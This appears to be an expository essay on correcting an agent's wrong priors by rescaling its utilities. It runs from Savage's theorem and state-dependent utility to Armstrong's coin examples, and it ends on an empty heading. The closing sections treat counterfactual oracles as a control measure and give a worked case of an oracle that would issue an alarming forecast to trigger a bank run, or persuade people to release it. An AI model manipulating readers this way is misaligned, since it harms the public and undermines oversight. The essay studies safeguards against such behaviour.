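# Misspecified priors and reparameterised utilities in AI objectives

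## What it means to correct a wrong belief by changing a utility

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, has several acts open to it, and what comes of each act depends on which of several possible states of the world is the true one. The agent assigns every state a probability. It also assigns every pairing of an act with a state a utility, a number for how good it would be to have done that act in that state. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, in which each state counts in proportion to its probability:

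EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a,s)

Here a stands for an act, s for a state, and Σ for a sum over all the states. The agent takes the act with the highest total.

Probability and utility enter this formula only as a product. An agent that thinks floods are half as likely as they are, but minds them about twice as much as its designer does, will build much the same levees as an agent with accurate beliefs and the designer's values. So a designer can sometimes compensate for an agent's mistaken probabilities by changing what it values. This matters for artificial intelligence because the people who build a system usually choose its objective, or the reward that shapes it, but have much less control over its beliefs.

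The designer's probabilities are p and the agent's are q. The designer intends the utility u but gives the agent a changed utility u' instead. p is only the designer's best judgement, and if it is wrong too, the correction will reproduce the designer's error.

### Priors, evidence and utilities that vary with the state

Suppose a controller on a fruit farm decides each evening whether to cover the trees. There are two possible states, frost tonight and no frost. The prior is the probability the controller gives each state before seeing the evidence, say 0.2 for frost and 0.8 for no frost. The controller then observes that the sky is clear at dusk. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if a given state is true, say 0.9 for frost and 0.3 for no frost. The posterior is the probability of each state after seeing the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.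 That product is 0.18 for frost and 0.24 for no frost, so the posterior probability of frost is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. This is Bayes' rule, and an agent that uses it to revise its probabilities is a Bayesian agent.

A misspecified prior is a prior q that differs from the designer's prior p. For example, the controller might have learned its prior from records of a milder valley and so start every evening with a probability of 0.05.

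The remaining term is state-dependent utility, a utility that may assign different values to the same outcome in different states. Insurance economists, for example, routinely assume that how much a sum of money is worth to someone depends on whether they are well or ill.

### The correction for a single decision

Left with the intended utility u and its own prior q, the agent ranks acts by Σ q(s) × u(a,s). The designer wants them ranked by Σ p(s) × u(a,s). To get there, the designer multiplies the utility in each state by a correction factor, the ratio p(s)/q(s):

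u'(a,s) = u(a,s) × p(s)/q(s)

The agent then computes

Σ q(s) × u'(a,s) = Σ q(s) × u(a,s) × p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s) × u(a,s)

The q cancels in every state, leaving the total the designer would have computed. Since this holds for each act, the ranking of acts and the margins between them match the designer's. The changed function u' is the reparameterised utility. The agent still believes the probability of frost is 0.05.

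Suppose covering the trees on the farm is worth 90 whatever the weather, while leaving them uncovered is worth 100 on a mild night and 20 on a frosty one. The designer assigns frost a probability of 0.2, and the controller assigns it 0.05. The correction factor is 0.2/0.05 = 4 for frost and 0.8/0.95, about 0.842, for no frost.

| | Cover the trees | Leave them uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intended utility u: frost / no frost | 90 / 90 | 20 / 100 |
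| Expected utility with the designer's p | 90 | 84 |
| Expected utility with the controller's q | 90 | 96 |
| Changed utility u': frost / no frost | 360 / 75.8 | 80 / 84.2 |
| Expected changed utility with the controller's q | 90 | 84 |

With the intended utility the controller leaves the trees bare. With the changed one it covers them, and its totals match the designer's exactly.

The designer only has to get the sizes of the factors p(s)/q(s) right relative to each other, because doubling all of them doubles every act's total and leaves the ranking of acts unchanged. Adding to u' an amount that depends on the state but not on the act also preserves the ranking, since it changes every total equally. Finance has long done the reverse, adjusting probabilities instead of utilities. Analysts who price options often use "risk-neutral" probabilities, which typically give bad outcomes more weight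 than anyone thinks they deserve, so that they can treat a dollar as worth the same in good times and bad.

### What the cancellation depends on

The utility must be able to vary with the state, even when the outcome is the same. Suppose one ticket pays a box of apples if there is frost, and another pays the same box if there is none. The designer gives frost a probability of 0.6 and the agent gives it 0.4, so the designer wants the frost ticket. An agent that values a box equally in both states will pick the other one, however much it values apples. (If a box had negative value to the agent, it would pick the frost ticket, but it would rather have no ticket at all.) The designer can correct the agent's choice by making a box worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units to it if there is frost and 0.4/0.6, about 0.67, if there is none. Whatever computes the agent's utility must therefore register which state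 occurred. A reward that only counts boxes can't apply these different values.

The correction also requires that the agent's acts not affect the probabilities of the states. The derivation assumes this by writing p(s) and q(s), which don't depend on the act a. If pulling the covers changed the chance of frost, each act would have its own probabilities and its own ratio between them, so a single factor per state could be right for one act and wrong for another.

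Finally, q must not be zero anywhere that p is positive. The factor would then require division by zero, and no finite utility could replace it, because zero times any number is zero. A controller certain that frost never comes will leave the trees uncovered however large the penalty. The reverse mismatch is harmless, because if the agent gives positive probability to a state the designer has ruled out, the factor is zero and that state drops out of the sum. When q is positive but much smaller than p, the correction is valid, but a small error in the designer's estimate of q can greatly change the state's weight. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.001, the factor is 100. If q is really 0.002, the agent will give that state twice the weight it should.

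### Savage's theorem and the belief that choices seem to reveal

This cancellation was a nuisance to economists and statisticians who wanted to infer a person's beliefs from their choices. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls this method the betting approach. If someone who likes money would rather bet it on rain than on sunshine, they presumably think rain is more likely.

The best-known theorem behind the approach comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage starts with a set of states, a set of consequences, and all the ways of assigning a consequence to each state, which he calls acts. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy his postulates, there is a utility function on consequences and a probability measure on states such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility is unique apart from the choice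 of a zero and a unit, and given that utility, the probability is unique too. The theorem therefore seems to recover a person's beliefs from their choices alone.

Savage's prior is unique only given a utility that depends on the consequence alone, so that a hundred dollars is worth the same in every state. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, shows that without this restriction, infinitely many priors fit the same choices. If we divide the utility in each state by any positive, bounded function γ(s), multiply the state's probability by γ(s), and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, the new pair ranks every act exactly as the old pair did. Setting γ(s) = q(s)/p(s) recovers the designer's correction.

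The uniqueness of the probability in Savage's theorem rests on the convention that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state. Karni points out that the postulates do not imply this convention, and that nobody can test it within Savage's framework, because a person who violates it can make the same choices as a person who satisfies it.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in private correspondence. The economist Jacques Drèze first published Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* in 1987, as an appendix to his own essay on state-dependent preferences. The correspondence describes a case that decision theorists still use, in which Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. The question is whether anyone can find out how likely Mr. Smith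 thinks she is to survive by offering him bets.

Baccelli gives a numerical version of the case, and adds that Mr. Smith might be a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation. Suppose he thinks success and failure equally likely. If she lives, a prize of x is worth x to him. If she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so the same prize is worth x/2. A prize of 100 then has an expected utility of 50 if it depends on her survival and 25 if it depends on her death, so he will always prefer to bet on survival. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and someone applying Savage's method would infer that he thinks survival more likely than death, with a probability of two thirds on these numbers. This is an as-if belief, the probability one would infer from his choices by assuming he had the ordinary utility. If Mrs. Smith took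 it as his medical opinion, she would decide about surgery on the basis of a two-thirds chance of survival, when he actually thinks the chance is one half.

Other reactions to her death show that some changes in utility cannot pass for a change in belief. Suppose the odds are still even, but widowhood would make Mr. Smith cautious, so that x would be worth only √x to him. He would rather stake a prize of 100 on a one-in-ten event that includes her survival (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of 9, he would switch (0.9 against 1.5). No single probability fits both choices, so an observer can see that something is wrong. If widowhood would instead make him an ascetic who finds money a burden, he would bet as if he thought her death less likely than an event that cannot happen. A designer can therefore make a change in utility exactly offset a wrong probability only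 by multiplying the utility in each state by a positive number, with or without adding a constant.

If her death would leave Mr. Smith so devastated that no prize mattered, every bet on it would be worthless to him. His preferences would again satisfy all the postulates, but Savage's method would have to give her death a probability of zero, even though he puts it at one half. Baccelli distinguishes events that are null because the agent thinks them impossible from events that are null because the agent does not care what it receives in them. The agent's choices look the same in both cases, but the difference matters to a designer. Giving every outcome in a state the same utility can make the agent's choices ignore that state even if it thinks the state possible, whereas no change to the utility can make its choices depend on a state it has ruled out.

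If a hundred dollars in widowhood counts as a different consequence from a hundred dollars with one's wife alive, and every other consequence likewise includes its state, then no prize is available in two states and no bet can compare the same prize across states. This description may be more careful, but, as Baccelli remarks of approaches in the tradition of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, it makes the problem impossible to express rather than solving it. Baccelli also concludes that choices reveal very little about the probabilities people assign. If someone's choices show that an event matters to them, they give it some probability above zero, but it doesn't follow which of two events they think more likely.

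### What counts as constant, and whether a prior is needed

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, use two currencies to show the hidden convention. In a version with simpler numbers than theirs, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 200 in another, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first state and a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant value across the states, the trader thinks the states equally likely. But the same trader is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second. If yen have constant value, the trader thinks the first state is twice as likely as the second. Both readings use a state-independent utility and fit every choice the trader makes between sums of money. The "unique" probability is therefore unique only after someone decides which currency has constant value, and the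 trader's choices do not settle that.

Mr. Smith's case might have seemed a matter of grief and other extremes. The currency example needs nothing but an exchange rate.

The statistician Herman Rubin went further and asked whether a rational agent needs a separate prior at all. He concluded that it does not in a 1987 paper whose title includes the phrase "non-separability of utility from prior". Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, reports that Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour and made his axioms as weak as he could to find one. Rubin assumed a rule that picks the acceptable acts from any set, with random mixtures allowed, rather than preferences between pairs of acts. His axioms require, among other things, that choices stay consistent when the set shrinks, and that someone who will face one of several problems at random should choose in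 each as if it stood alone. He named the second of these "nature isn't against you". From these and some technical conditions he derived a utility for each fixed state. One further axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, gave him an overall utility for the case where the state is unknown.

That overall utility was a weighted sum of the utilities for the separate states, so Rubin had returned to something very like Bayesian behaviour. The weights need not be probabilities, however, because each state's utility has an arbitrary unit. If Uᵢ represents the agent's choices in state i, so does aᵢUᵢ for any positive aᵢ. Even when the agent has a proper prior λᵢ, the weight on state i is the product λᵢaᵢ, and choices alone cannot determine λᵢ and aᵢ separately. Rubin compared this difficulty to that of a committee, because going from a known state to an uncertain one is formally like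 going from one decision-maker to a group, and there is no agreed way to compare one person's units of utility with another's.

Rubin did not consider this a defect in the agent. According to Wechsler, Rubin's view was that an agent can behave coherently, and count as Bayesian, without separating utility from prior, and that anyone who wants the separation can add axioms that force it. This is encouraging for a designer, at least for a single decision, because if the weights are right, the behaviour is right, however the agent internally divides them into likelihood and importance.

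Later writers agree that ordinary choices leave the agent's belief undetermined, but disagree about how to recover it. Drèze and Rustichini, in a survey for the *Handbook of Utility Theory*, conclude that choices do not identify probabilities in "games against nature", where the agent cannot influence which state comes about, and suggest turning to hypothetical preferences. Others, including Karni, look for extra information in situations where the agent can influence the odds. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, rejects the view that a solution is possible only in such situations. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, argues that the usual axioms allow still more representations of the same preferences, because utilities and probabilities can be made to vary with the act as well as with the state.

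### Why a designer would bother

A designer who can easily correct a wrong belief has little reason to do anything else. Changing the utility instead makes sense when the prior is hard to replace. The fruit farm's controller, for example, may have come from a supplier that lets the buyer change the table of penalties but not the frost model. A grower who knows the local climate can adjust the penalties by the correction factor and get the right decision tonight. It is harder to determine whether the same adjustment still works after the controller has seen some evidence.

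The other reason is that designers may have no way to edit the prior. The controller contains a number for frost, but a system whose behaviour was shaped by a reward signal may contain no such number. Nobody wrote its beliefs in, so there is no entry to overwrite, and the reward is what its designers can change. A repair through the utility would be most useful for such a system, but it is also hardest to compute there. The factor p(s)/q(s) depends on q, the agent's own belief. A designer who cannot look inside the system has to estimate q from its behaviour, which, by the argument that refuted Savage's uniqueness claim, determines only the product of its beliefs and its values.

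## A coin of unknown bias: which corrections survive new evidence

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that changing an agent's utility and changing its prior stop being equivalent once the agent starts to learn. A designer who wants an AI to act as if a coin favoured heads could give it a prior of 2/3 for heads. But if the coin is fair, the AI's probability will move closer to 1/2 the more it studies the coin. If the designer instead doubles the AI's reward in worlds where the coin lands heads, the AI will keep acting as if heads had probability 2/3, however much data it collects.

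Earlier that year, in *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong had shown that for an event X the AI can't affect, doubling the utility in every world where X happens changes its choices exactly as doubling the odds of X would. He preferred to change the utility because he thought it was dangerous to give an AI false beliefs, partly since they might not be stable. Commenters questioned how one method could be safe and the other dangerous if both lead to the same choices in every case. One reply pointed out that a designer who wanted to raise the probability of X would ordinarily scale up every world in which X happens, for example by doubling its probability. That is equivalent both to observing evidence for X and to Armstrong's change in the utility.

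Armstrong's coin seems to be the case they asked for, in which the data erase one change but not the other. But the reply is also correct, because "raising the probability of heads" can mean changing either of two priors.

### The bias of the coin and the result of the flip

Suppose the coin is either fair or lands heads 5/6 of the time, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. Its probability for heads on the next flip is then 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/6 = 2/3. This is an average over two hypotheses, and each flip the agent watches is evidence about which one is true, so the prior matters less as flips accumulate. If the coin is fair, the agent will eventually become almost certain of that, and its probability for heads will fall towards 1/2.

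Doubling the probability of every world in which the next flip lands heads is a different change, because a world includes the result of that flip as well as the coin's bias. If everyone knows the coin is fair, the agent still treats it as fair after the doubling but expects this flip to land heads with probability 2/3, and no record of earlier flips is evidence against this. If the evidence alone would give heads odds of r to 1, the agent acts on odds of 2r to 1 whether the probability or the reward is doubled.

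Armstrong worked through this in *Utility, probability and false beliefs*, which he published in November 2015 after Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked why he changed utilities and not probabilities. He found that putting extra weight on an outcome acts like a single artificial update, after which the agent learns normally. So the 2/3 in his coin example isn't generally permanent. If the flips show that the coin favours tails two to one, an agent with a doubled reward for heads will act as if the odds were even. The artificial update also affects what the agent appears to believe about causes. If someone picks at random between a coin that nearly always lands heads and one that nearly always lands tails, an agent with the doubled reward will act as if the heads coin were about twice as likely to have been picked.

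Armstrong shows that an agent whose odds for heads stay fixed whatever it learns, say at 2 to 1, doesn't maximise expected utility under any probability distribution, unless those odds are zero or infinite. Given strong evidence that each coin is biased, the agent would more or less ignore news about which coin was in use.

A comment on the same post describes how to make the artificial update by changing the AI's beliefs instead. The AI imagines a coin whose bias depends on whether X is true, and conditions on it having come up heads. This hardly complicates the AI's design, since it already has to condition on its observations. Armstrong granted that for this sort of agent the choice between the methods was arguably a matter of taste. He still preferred to leave the probabilities alone because the agent might use them for induction, false beliefs might interfere with self-improvement, and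 an agent with ordinary probabilities might be easier to correct later.

### Correcting the payoffs on heads

To repair a mistaken agent, a designer has to decide which of these priors is wrong. Suppose the designer thinks biased coins are rare and gives the fair coin a probability of 0.9, while the agent gives it 1/2. The designer's probability for heads is then 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 5/6 = 8/15, or 53.3%, while the agent's is 66.7%.

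The obvious repair is to assume that only the probability of heads is wrong, and to multiply each payoff by the correct probability of its outcome divided by the wrong one. This factor is 8/15 ÷ 2/3 = 0.8 for heads and 7/15 ÷ 1/3 = 1.4 for tails. Only their ratio matters, so the designer can leave the payoffs on tails alone and multiply the payoffs on heads by 4/7. This correction is exact before any flips.

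The agent now watches ten flips, five of which land heads. A fair coin is about 18.9 times as likely as the biased one to produce this result, so the agent's probability for the fair coin rises from 50% to 95%, and its probability for heads falls to 51.7%. The agent has nearly corrected its belief, but the multiplier of 4/7 still applies and makes it act as if heads had a probability of only 38%. The designer, who has seen the same flips, puts the probability of heads at 50.2%.

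Suppose the agent can choose between a ticket that pays 100 on heads and one that pays 80 on tails. The designer wants the heads ticket both before and after the flips. The agent with the 4/7 multiplier picks the heads ticket before the flips, but afterwards it values that ticket at 0.517 × 57.1 = 29.5 and the tails ticket at 0.483 × 80 = 38.7, so it switches to tails. An agent with no correction would pick the heads ticket both times, as the designer wants.

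The table gives the as-if probability of heads on the next flip after various records.

| Flips seen so far | Designer | Agent with no correction | Heads payoffs × 4/7 | Payoffs × 1.8 if fair, × 0.2 if biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 1 head in 2 | 51.9% | 61.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| 2 heads in 4 | 51.1% | 57.9% | 44.0% | 51.1% |
| 5 heads in 10 | 50.2% | 51.7% | 37.9% | 50.2% |
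| 8 heads in 10 | 64.1% | 79.0% | 68.2% | 64.1% |
| Very many, half of them heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 36.4% | 50.0% |

After four flips split evenly between heads and tails, the correction by outcome is already slightly worse than no correction. It does better after eight heads in ten, because that record leaves real doubt about which coin it is, so the agent's bad prior still matters. After five heads in ten, the right multiplier would be about 0.94, but the designer's is still 4/7 because it was calculated from the agent's ignorance at the start.

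### Correcting the hypotheses about the coin

The last column of the table applies the correction factor to the hypotheses that the prior ranges over. Every payoff, on heads or tails, is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the coin is fair and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is biased. The agent's choices then match the designer's after any record of flips.

The proof takes one line more than the cancellation for a single decision. Write ℓ(x|s) for the likelihood of evidence x in state s, and suppose the designer and the agent agree on it. Let P(x) = Σ p(s) × ℓ(x|s) be the probability the designer gave the evidence before seeing it, and let Q(x) be the agent's. By Bayes' rule the agent's posterior q(s|x) is q(s) × ℓ(x|s) / Q(x), so its expected changed utility for an act a is

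Σ q(s|x) × u(a,s) × p(s)/q(s) = Σ p(s) × ℓ(x|s) × u(a,s) / Q(x)

The wrong prior has cancelled. The designer's posterior p(s|x) is p(s) × ℓ(x|s) / P(x), so the right-hand side equals

[P(x)/Q(x)] × Σ p(s|x) × u(a,s)

The sum is what the designer would compute after seeing x. The bracketed term is a positive number that depends on the evidence but not on the act, so it multiplies every act's total by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. After five heads in ten flips, this factor is about 1.72, so the agent values the heads ticket at 86.3 and the tails ticket at 68.5, while the designer values them at 50.2 and 39.8.

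Karni gives essentially this proof but draws a conclusion from it that is discouraging for economists. Someone's choices at a single moment leave their prior open, and watching them revise those choices in the light of evidence doesn't reveal it either, at least when their acts can't influence the state. This is because every pairing of a prior with a suitably scaled utility predicts the same revisions. The designer needs this equivalence so that a utility scaled to correct for a wrong prior still corrects for it after new evidence.

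The result is less surprising if we imagine the agent choosing a complete plan before it sees any evidence, with an act for each piece of evidence it might see. In a given state, a plan's expected utility depends on the likelihoods and the utilities, which the designer and agent share apart from the correction factor. The one-decision argument therefore applies to plans, and both rank them alike. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* sets out the remaining step. For an agent that maximises expected utility, choosing the best plan in advance gives the same acts as waiting for the evidence and choosing the best act on the posterior, as long as the acts available to it after one piece of evidence don't depend on what it would have done after another.

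The simplest application is a choice between two statistical models, where correctly picking the first is worth υ₁ and the second υ₂. If their priors are π₁ and π₂, the best rule picks the second model when the evidence favours it by a ratio of more than υ₁π₁/(υ₂π₂). A designer who gives the fair coin a prior of 0.9, and values both correct answers equally, will call the coin biased only if the flips favour bias by more than 9 to 1. An agent with even priors has the same threshold if it values correctly picking "fair" at 1.8 and "biased" at 0.2. Eight heads in ten favour the biased coin by 6.6 to 1, so both call the coin fair, while nine heads favour it by 33 to 1, so both call it biased.

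The correction on heads can still be right in some cases. Suppose the designer agreed with the agent about the coin but knew that someone was going to tamper with the next toss. The agent would then be wrong only about that toss. Watching earlier flips would not fix the mistake, so the right correction would be a multiplier on heads that stays the same however many flips the agent sees.

### Payoffs on things that nobody observes

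Correcting by hypothesis means making the payoff depend on the coin's bias, which may never be known for certain. This works if the agent computes expected utilities from its own model, because the designer can enter 1.8 and 0.2 in the utility function and the model supplies the probabilities. But a payoff that comes from outside the agent has to depend on something observable, such as how the coin lands.

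A comment on a second copy of *Utility vs Probability* shows when a utility that depends only on outcomes can replace a change of prior. It covers two acts, several possible worlds and any number of experiments that give evidence about which world is real. The agent's behaviour in all the experiments depends on one number for each world, which is the world's prior probability multiplied by how much better one act is than the other there. To replace a change of prior, the designer has to find utilities for the outcomes that give the same numbers as the new prior would, for every world at once.

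That gives one equation per world, so the designer needs more outcomes than worlds to be sure of a solution. The comment's algebra implies this, because it requires a matrix with a row for each world and a column for each outcome to have a right inverse. But its closing remark says the requirement should hold in most practical cases because there will be more worlds than outcomes, which is when it fails.

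Because the coin has only two possible biases, a solution exists with payoffs that depend only on the flip, though it is an odd one. For a ticket that pays 100 on heads, the agent should assign a value of 1.8 × 50 = 90 if the coin is fair and 0.2 × 83.3 = 16.7 if it is biased. The ticket has these average payoffs if it instead costs its holder 20 on heads and pays 200 on tails. This works after any record of earlier flips, but it turns a bet on heads into a bet on tails, because tails is evidence for a fair coin, the possibility that needs extra weight. If the coin could have a third bias, two payoffs would have to satisfy three equations, which is usually impossible.

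### A correction that leaves out the alternatives

A commenter on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes what looks like another failure of the correction. A founder's startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but the founder would feel better believing it has a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Either way, the expected profit is $0.9 billion. Suppose the founder then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed than if it will fail. The true probability rises from 10% to about 18%, and the expected profit to $1.64 billion. The founder's preferred 90% rises only to about 95%, and the expected profit to $0.95 billion. With a $1 billion payoff, matching the true expected profit would require an impossible 164% chance of success.

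The founder's mistake was to rescale only one payoff. Success and failure are the states here, and both parties agree on what the evidence means, so the full correction should survive new evidence. It multiplies every payoff, including the value of doing something else, by 1/9 if the startup would succeed and by 9 if it would fail. Suppose the founder could sell the idea now for $1.2 billion. After the good news, the founder should refuse, because continuing is worth $1.64 billion with the true numbers, but it is worth only 0.95 with the comfortable numbers, so the founder sells. Under the full correction, the sale is worth 1.2/9 if the startup would have succeeded and 1.2 × 9 if it would have failed. With about a 95% chance of success, that averages about 0.69, which is less than 0.95, so the founder correctly refuses.

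Nobody could have noticed the omission before the good news, because the rescaled sale also averaged exactly 1.2 at the founder's original 90%. A designer who tests a repair only on the agent's first decision can therefore miss that the repair is incomplete.

The post describes two philanthropists whose estimates new evidence would separate in the same way. April thinks research on AI alignment has a 10% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn gives it a 0.001% chance but values success at 100 trillion lives. Both therefore value the research at a billion lives in expectation, and they fund the same work. If they both saw a result that was a hundred times as likely in a world where the research succeeds, April's estimate would rise to about 9 billion lives and Autumn's to nearly 100 billion. April's rises less because a probability of 10% can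 grow at most tenfold.

### When the agent misreads the evidence

The proof assumes that designer and agent agree on the likelihoods. Karni has in mind likelihoods that are known frequencies. For example, if one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls and another contains twice as many red as black, everyone agrees how probable a red ball is from each, even if they disagree about which urn is on the table. He also suggests extending the theory to personal likelihoods by adding bets that pay on combinations of a hypothesis and an observation, but his sketch covers only observations that a hypothesis rules out or makes certain.

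Likelihoods can be wrong as easily as priors, and Hansen and Sargent argue for distinguishing the two kinds of error. A person may be unsure how much prior weight to give each of several models, and a model may also have the wrong likelihood, meaning that it gives wrong probabilities for what will be observed.

Suppose the flips reach the agent through a faulty logger that records each one twice. The designer knows this, but the agent treats every entry as a separate flip. It multiplies its odds that the coin is biased by 5/3 for each head it reads and by 1/3 for each tail. If the log shows ten heads, the agent multiplies its odds by (5/3)¹⁰, about 165. Only five flips took place, so the correct multiplier is (5/3)⁵, about 12.9. Even with the factors of 1.8 and 0.2 in place, the agent acts as if the coin were biased with a probability of 95%, while the designer's probability is 59%.

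To repair this, the designer would have to cut the weight on the biased coin by a further factor of 12.9. But if the log shows six heads and four tails, the agent has counted too much evidence in favour of the fair coin, and the weight on the biased coin must nearly double. No fixed factor can do both. In general, the factor for state s after evidence x is

p(s)/q(s) × p(x|s)/q(x|s)

up to a constant that is the same for every state. The second ratio equals one when the likelihoods agree. When they don't, the factor changes with what the agent has seen, and the changed utility must take the evidence as an argument along with the act and the state.

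In *Utility, probability and false beliefs*, Armstrong constructs a utility of this type. One agent in the paper judges objectively everything that leads up to an event, such as which coin someone will pick, but treats the odds of the event itself as fixed. Armstrong makes an ordinary expected utility maximiser behave the same way by dividing the utility of each result by its probability given the history before it. For our coin, with even odds as the target, payoffs on heads and tails both count double if the coin is fair. If it is biased, payoffs on heads count 1.2 times and payoffs on tails six times. The maximiser then learns which coin it has as well as anyone could, but bets as if heads and tails were equally likely with either coin. The method depends on the history containing everything relevant to the result. This stops being true once the coin has landed and people can look at it,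 and from then on the maximiser and the agent it imitated can behave differently.

Any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the whole history. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts an observation that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used in an argument about whether advanced AI must pursue goals. A creature that just twitches on the ground maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it actually does in each situation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

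A correction for wrong likelihoods therefore always exists, as long as the agent hasn't ruled out something the designer thinks possible. But it is of little use, because calculating its factors takes about as much work as finding the right act for every possible log. A designer who had found those acts could give the agent a utility of 1 for taking the right one and 0 for anything else, and the agent's beliefs would then play no part in its choices. To calculate the factors, the designer has to know how strongly each log really supports each hypothesis, and there are about 10³⁰ possible logs of a hundred entries.

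Sometimes a short rule covers every case. When the logger records each flip twice, the designer can divide the weight on each hypothesis by the square root of the likelihood the agent assigns to the log. But this rule just puts the correct reading of the log into the agent's utility instead of its beliefs.

One could exclude such utilities on the grounds that people care about how the world turns out, not about which acts followed which observations. Under that restriction, the twitching creature no longer maximises anything in particular. The designer also can no longer use the correction for the logger, since a utility over states of the world can't depend on what the log recorded.

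## A machine rewarded only if its message goes unread

In the examples so far, the designer wanted to undo an agent's mistake. But Armstrong mainly used changed utilities to make an AI with accurate beliefs act as if it believed something that it and its designer both know to be false.

The AI in question is an oracle, which only answers questions. Its answers still affect what people do, and a clever oracle might choose them for those effects. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, mentions the extreme case, where the oracle tries to persuade people to let it out.

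An oracle that was sure nobody would read its answers would have no reason to manipulate anyone. Armstrong therefore proposes putting a device between the oracle and its readers that very occasionally erases an answer at random. The oracle gets the same utility whenever an answer gets through, so its choice of answer can affect its utility only when the device erases it. It therefore chooses its answer for those rare cases, even though it still correctly predicts that people will almost certainly read what it writes.

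Suppose a regulator asks an oracle whether a bank will survive the month, and the oracle's utility is the accuracy of its forecast on a scale from 0 to 100. A calm forecast scores 80 on average, whether or not anyone reads it. An alarming forecast would score 5 if nobody read it but 99 if people did, because they would rush to withdraw their money. Suppose also that the device erases one answer in a hundred, a far higher rate than Armstrong intends, chosen to keep the numbers readable. With its ordinary utility, the oracle values the alarming forecast at 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 99 ≈ 98.1 and the calm one at 80, so it gives the alarming forecast and causes a bank run. If its utility is instead set to 0 whenever the answer is not erased, the alarming forecast is worth 0.05 and the calm one 0.8, so it gives the calm one.

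*Utility vs Probability* points out that this design is a case where the correction factor is zero. Here p is the belief the designer wants the oracle to act on, rather than the designer's own, and it gives zero probability to the answer getting through. The factor p(s)/q(s) for that state is therefore zero, whatever probability q the oracle gives it. Erasure is the only remaining state, so its factor can be any positive number. The designer doesn't have to estimate q, as long as the oracle thinks erasure is possible. The designer can also observe erasure, unlike the bias of a coin, so a payoff from outside the agent can depend on it.

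Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, calls this kind of machine a counterfactual oracle. *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, listed it among the safest designs.

*An Oracle standard trick*, which Armstrong posted in 2015, recommends the device as a default for any oracle that can use it. Some can't, for example because their designers define an accurate answer by how readers react to it. For these, Armstrong suggests isolating the first reader and making the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before that person could talk to anyone else. A commenter worried that this would distort the answers to some questions, since an imminent nuclear explosion would change the near future.

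Another commenter noticed a similar problem with the basic design. The oracle predicts what will happen if its answer disappears, so its predictions should get worse the more people rely on it. If every company consults the oracle before making decisions, it will forecast a stock market in which they have all suddenly lost access to its advice.

### Why chance does the erasing

A random event is easier to define than "nobody ever reads this message", which could fail in countless ways. Armstrong makes the same point about an off switch. Defining "nobody will ever press the button" is complicated, but the designer only has to specify one random event on the wire that carries the shutdown signal.

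Randomness also keeps the oracle's picture of the present accurate. If a human censor did the erasing, an erased answer would suggest that the censor had found something wrong with it, and the oracle would plan for a world with a suspicious censor. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong says that the belief he wants the oracle to act on should change its expectations about the future but hardly change its beliefs about the past. Random noise does this because the oracle can't work out what earlier events caused the erasure. If it could, the design might fail.

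### Whether identical behaviour can differ in safety

Armstrong could instead have given the oracle a prior of zero that anyone would read its answers, but he worried that false beliefs might be unstable. A commenter on one of his proposals added that false beliefs might spread to other beliefs or cause contradictions, such as an AI being certain of A and certain of B but not of both together.

A critic had asked under *Utility vs Probability* for a case where the two methods lead to different behaviour, and said that without one, Armstrong was at best obscuring the problem. Armstrong admitted that he really preferred changing the utility because all the suggestions he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail, so this "felt safer". He later gave a more specific reason. Changing one probability requires changing related ones to match, such as the probabilities of combined events,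 whereas changing the utility leaves them consistent. But he granted that changing a prior might avoid this problem too, and said he wasn't sure it was any different from changing the utility.

The critic seems to be right about behaviour, at least while erasure remains possible. If evidence rules out erasure completely, the agent with the zero prior has to divide by zero when it applies Bayes' rule, while the agent with the constant utility rates all its acts equally. One person in the thread thought "I am in an impossible world" was a more dangerous conclusion for an AI to reach than "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen".

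Armstrong later argued that an agent with ordinary probabilities would be easier to correct, and that argument is also strongest here. If designers decide they want the oracle to consider its readers after all, they can restore its old utility, and its beliefs will still be accurate. This wouldn't work for an oracle whose prior probability of having readers is zero.

### When the oracle learns that someone read its answer

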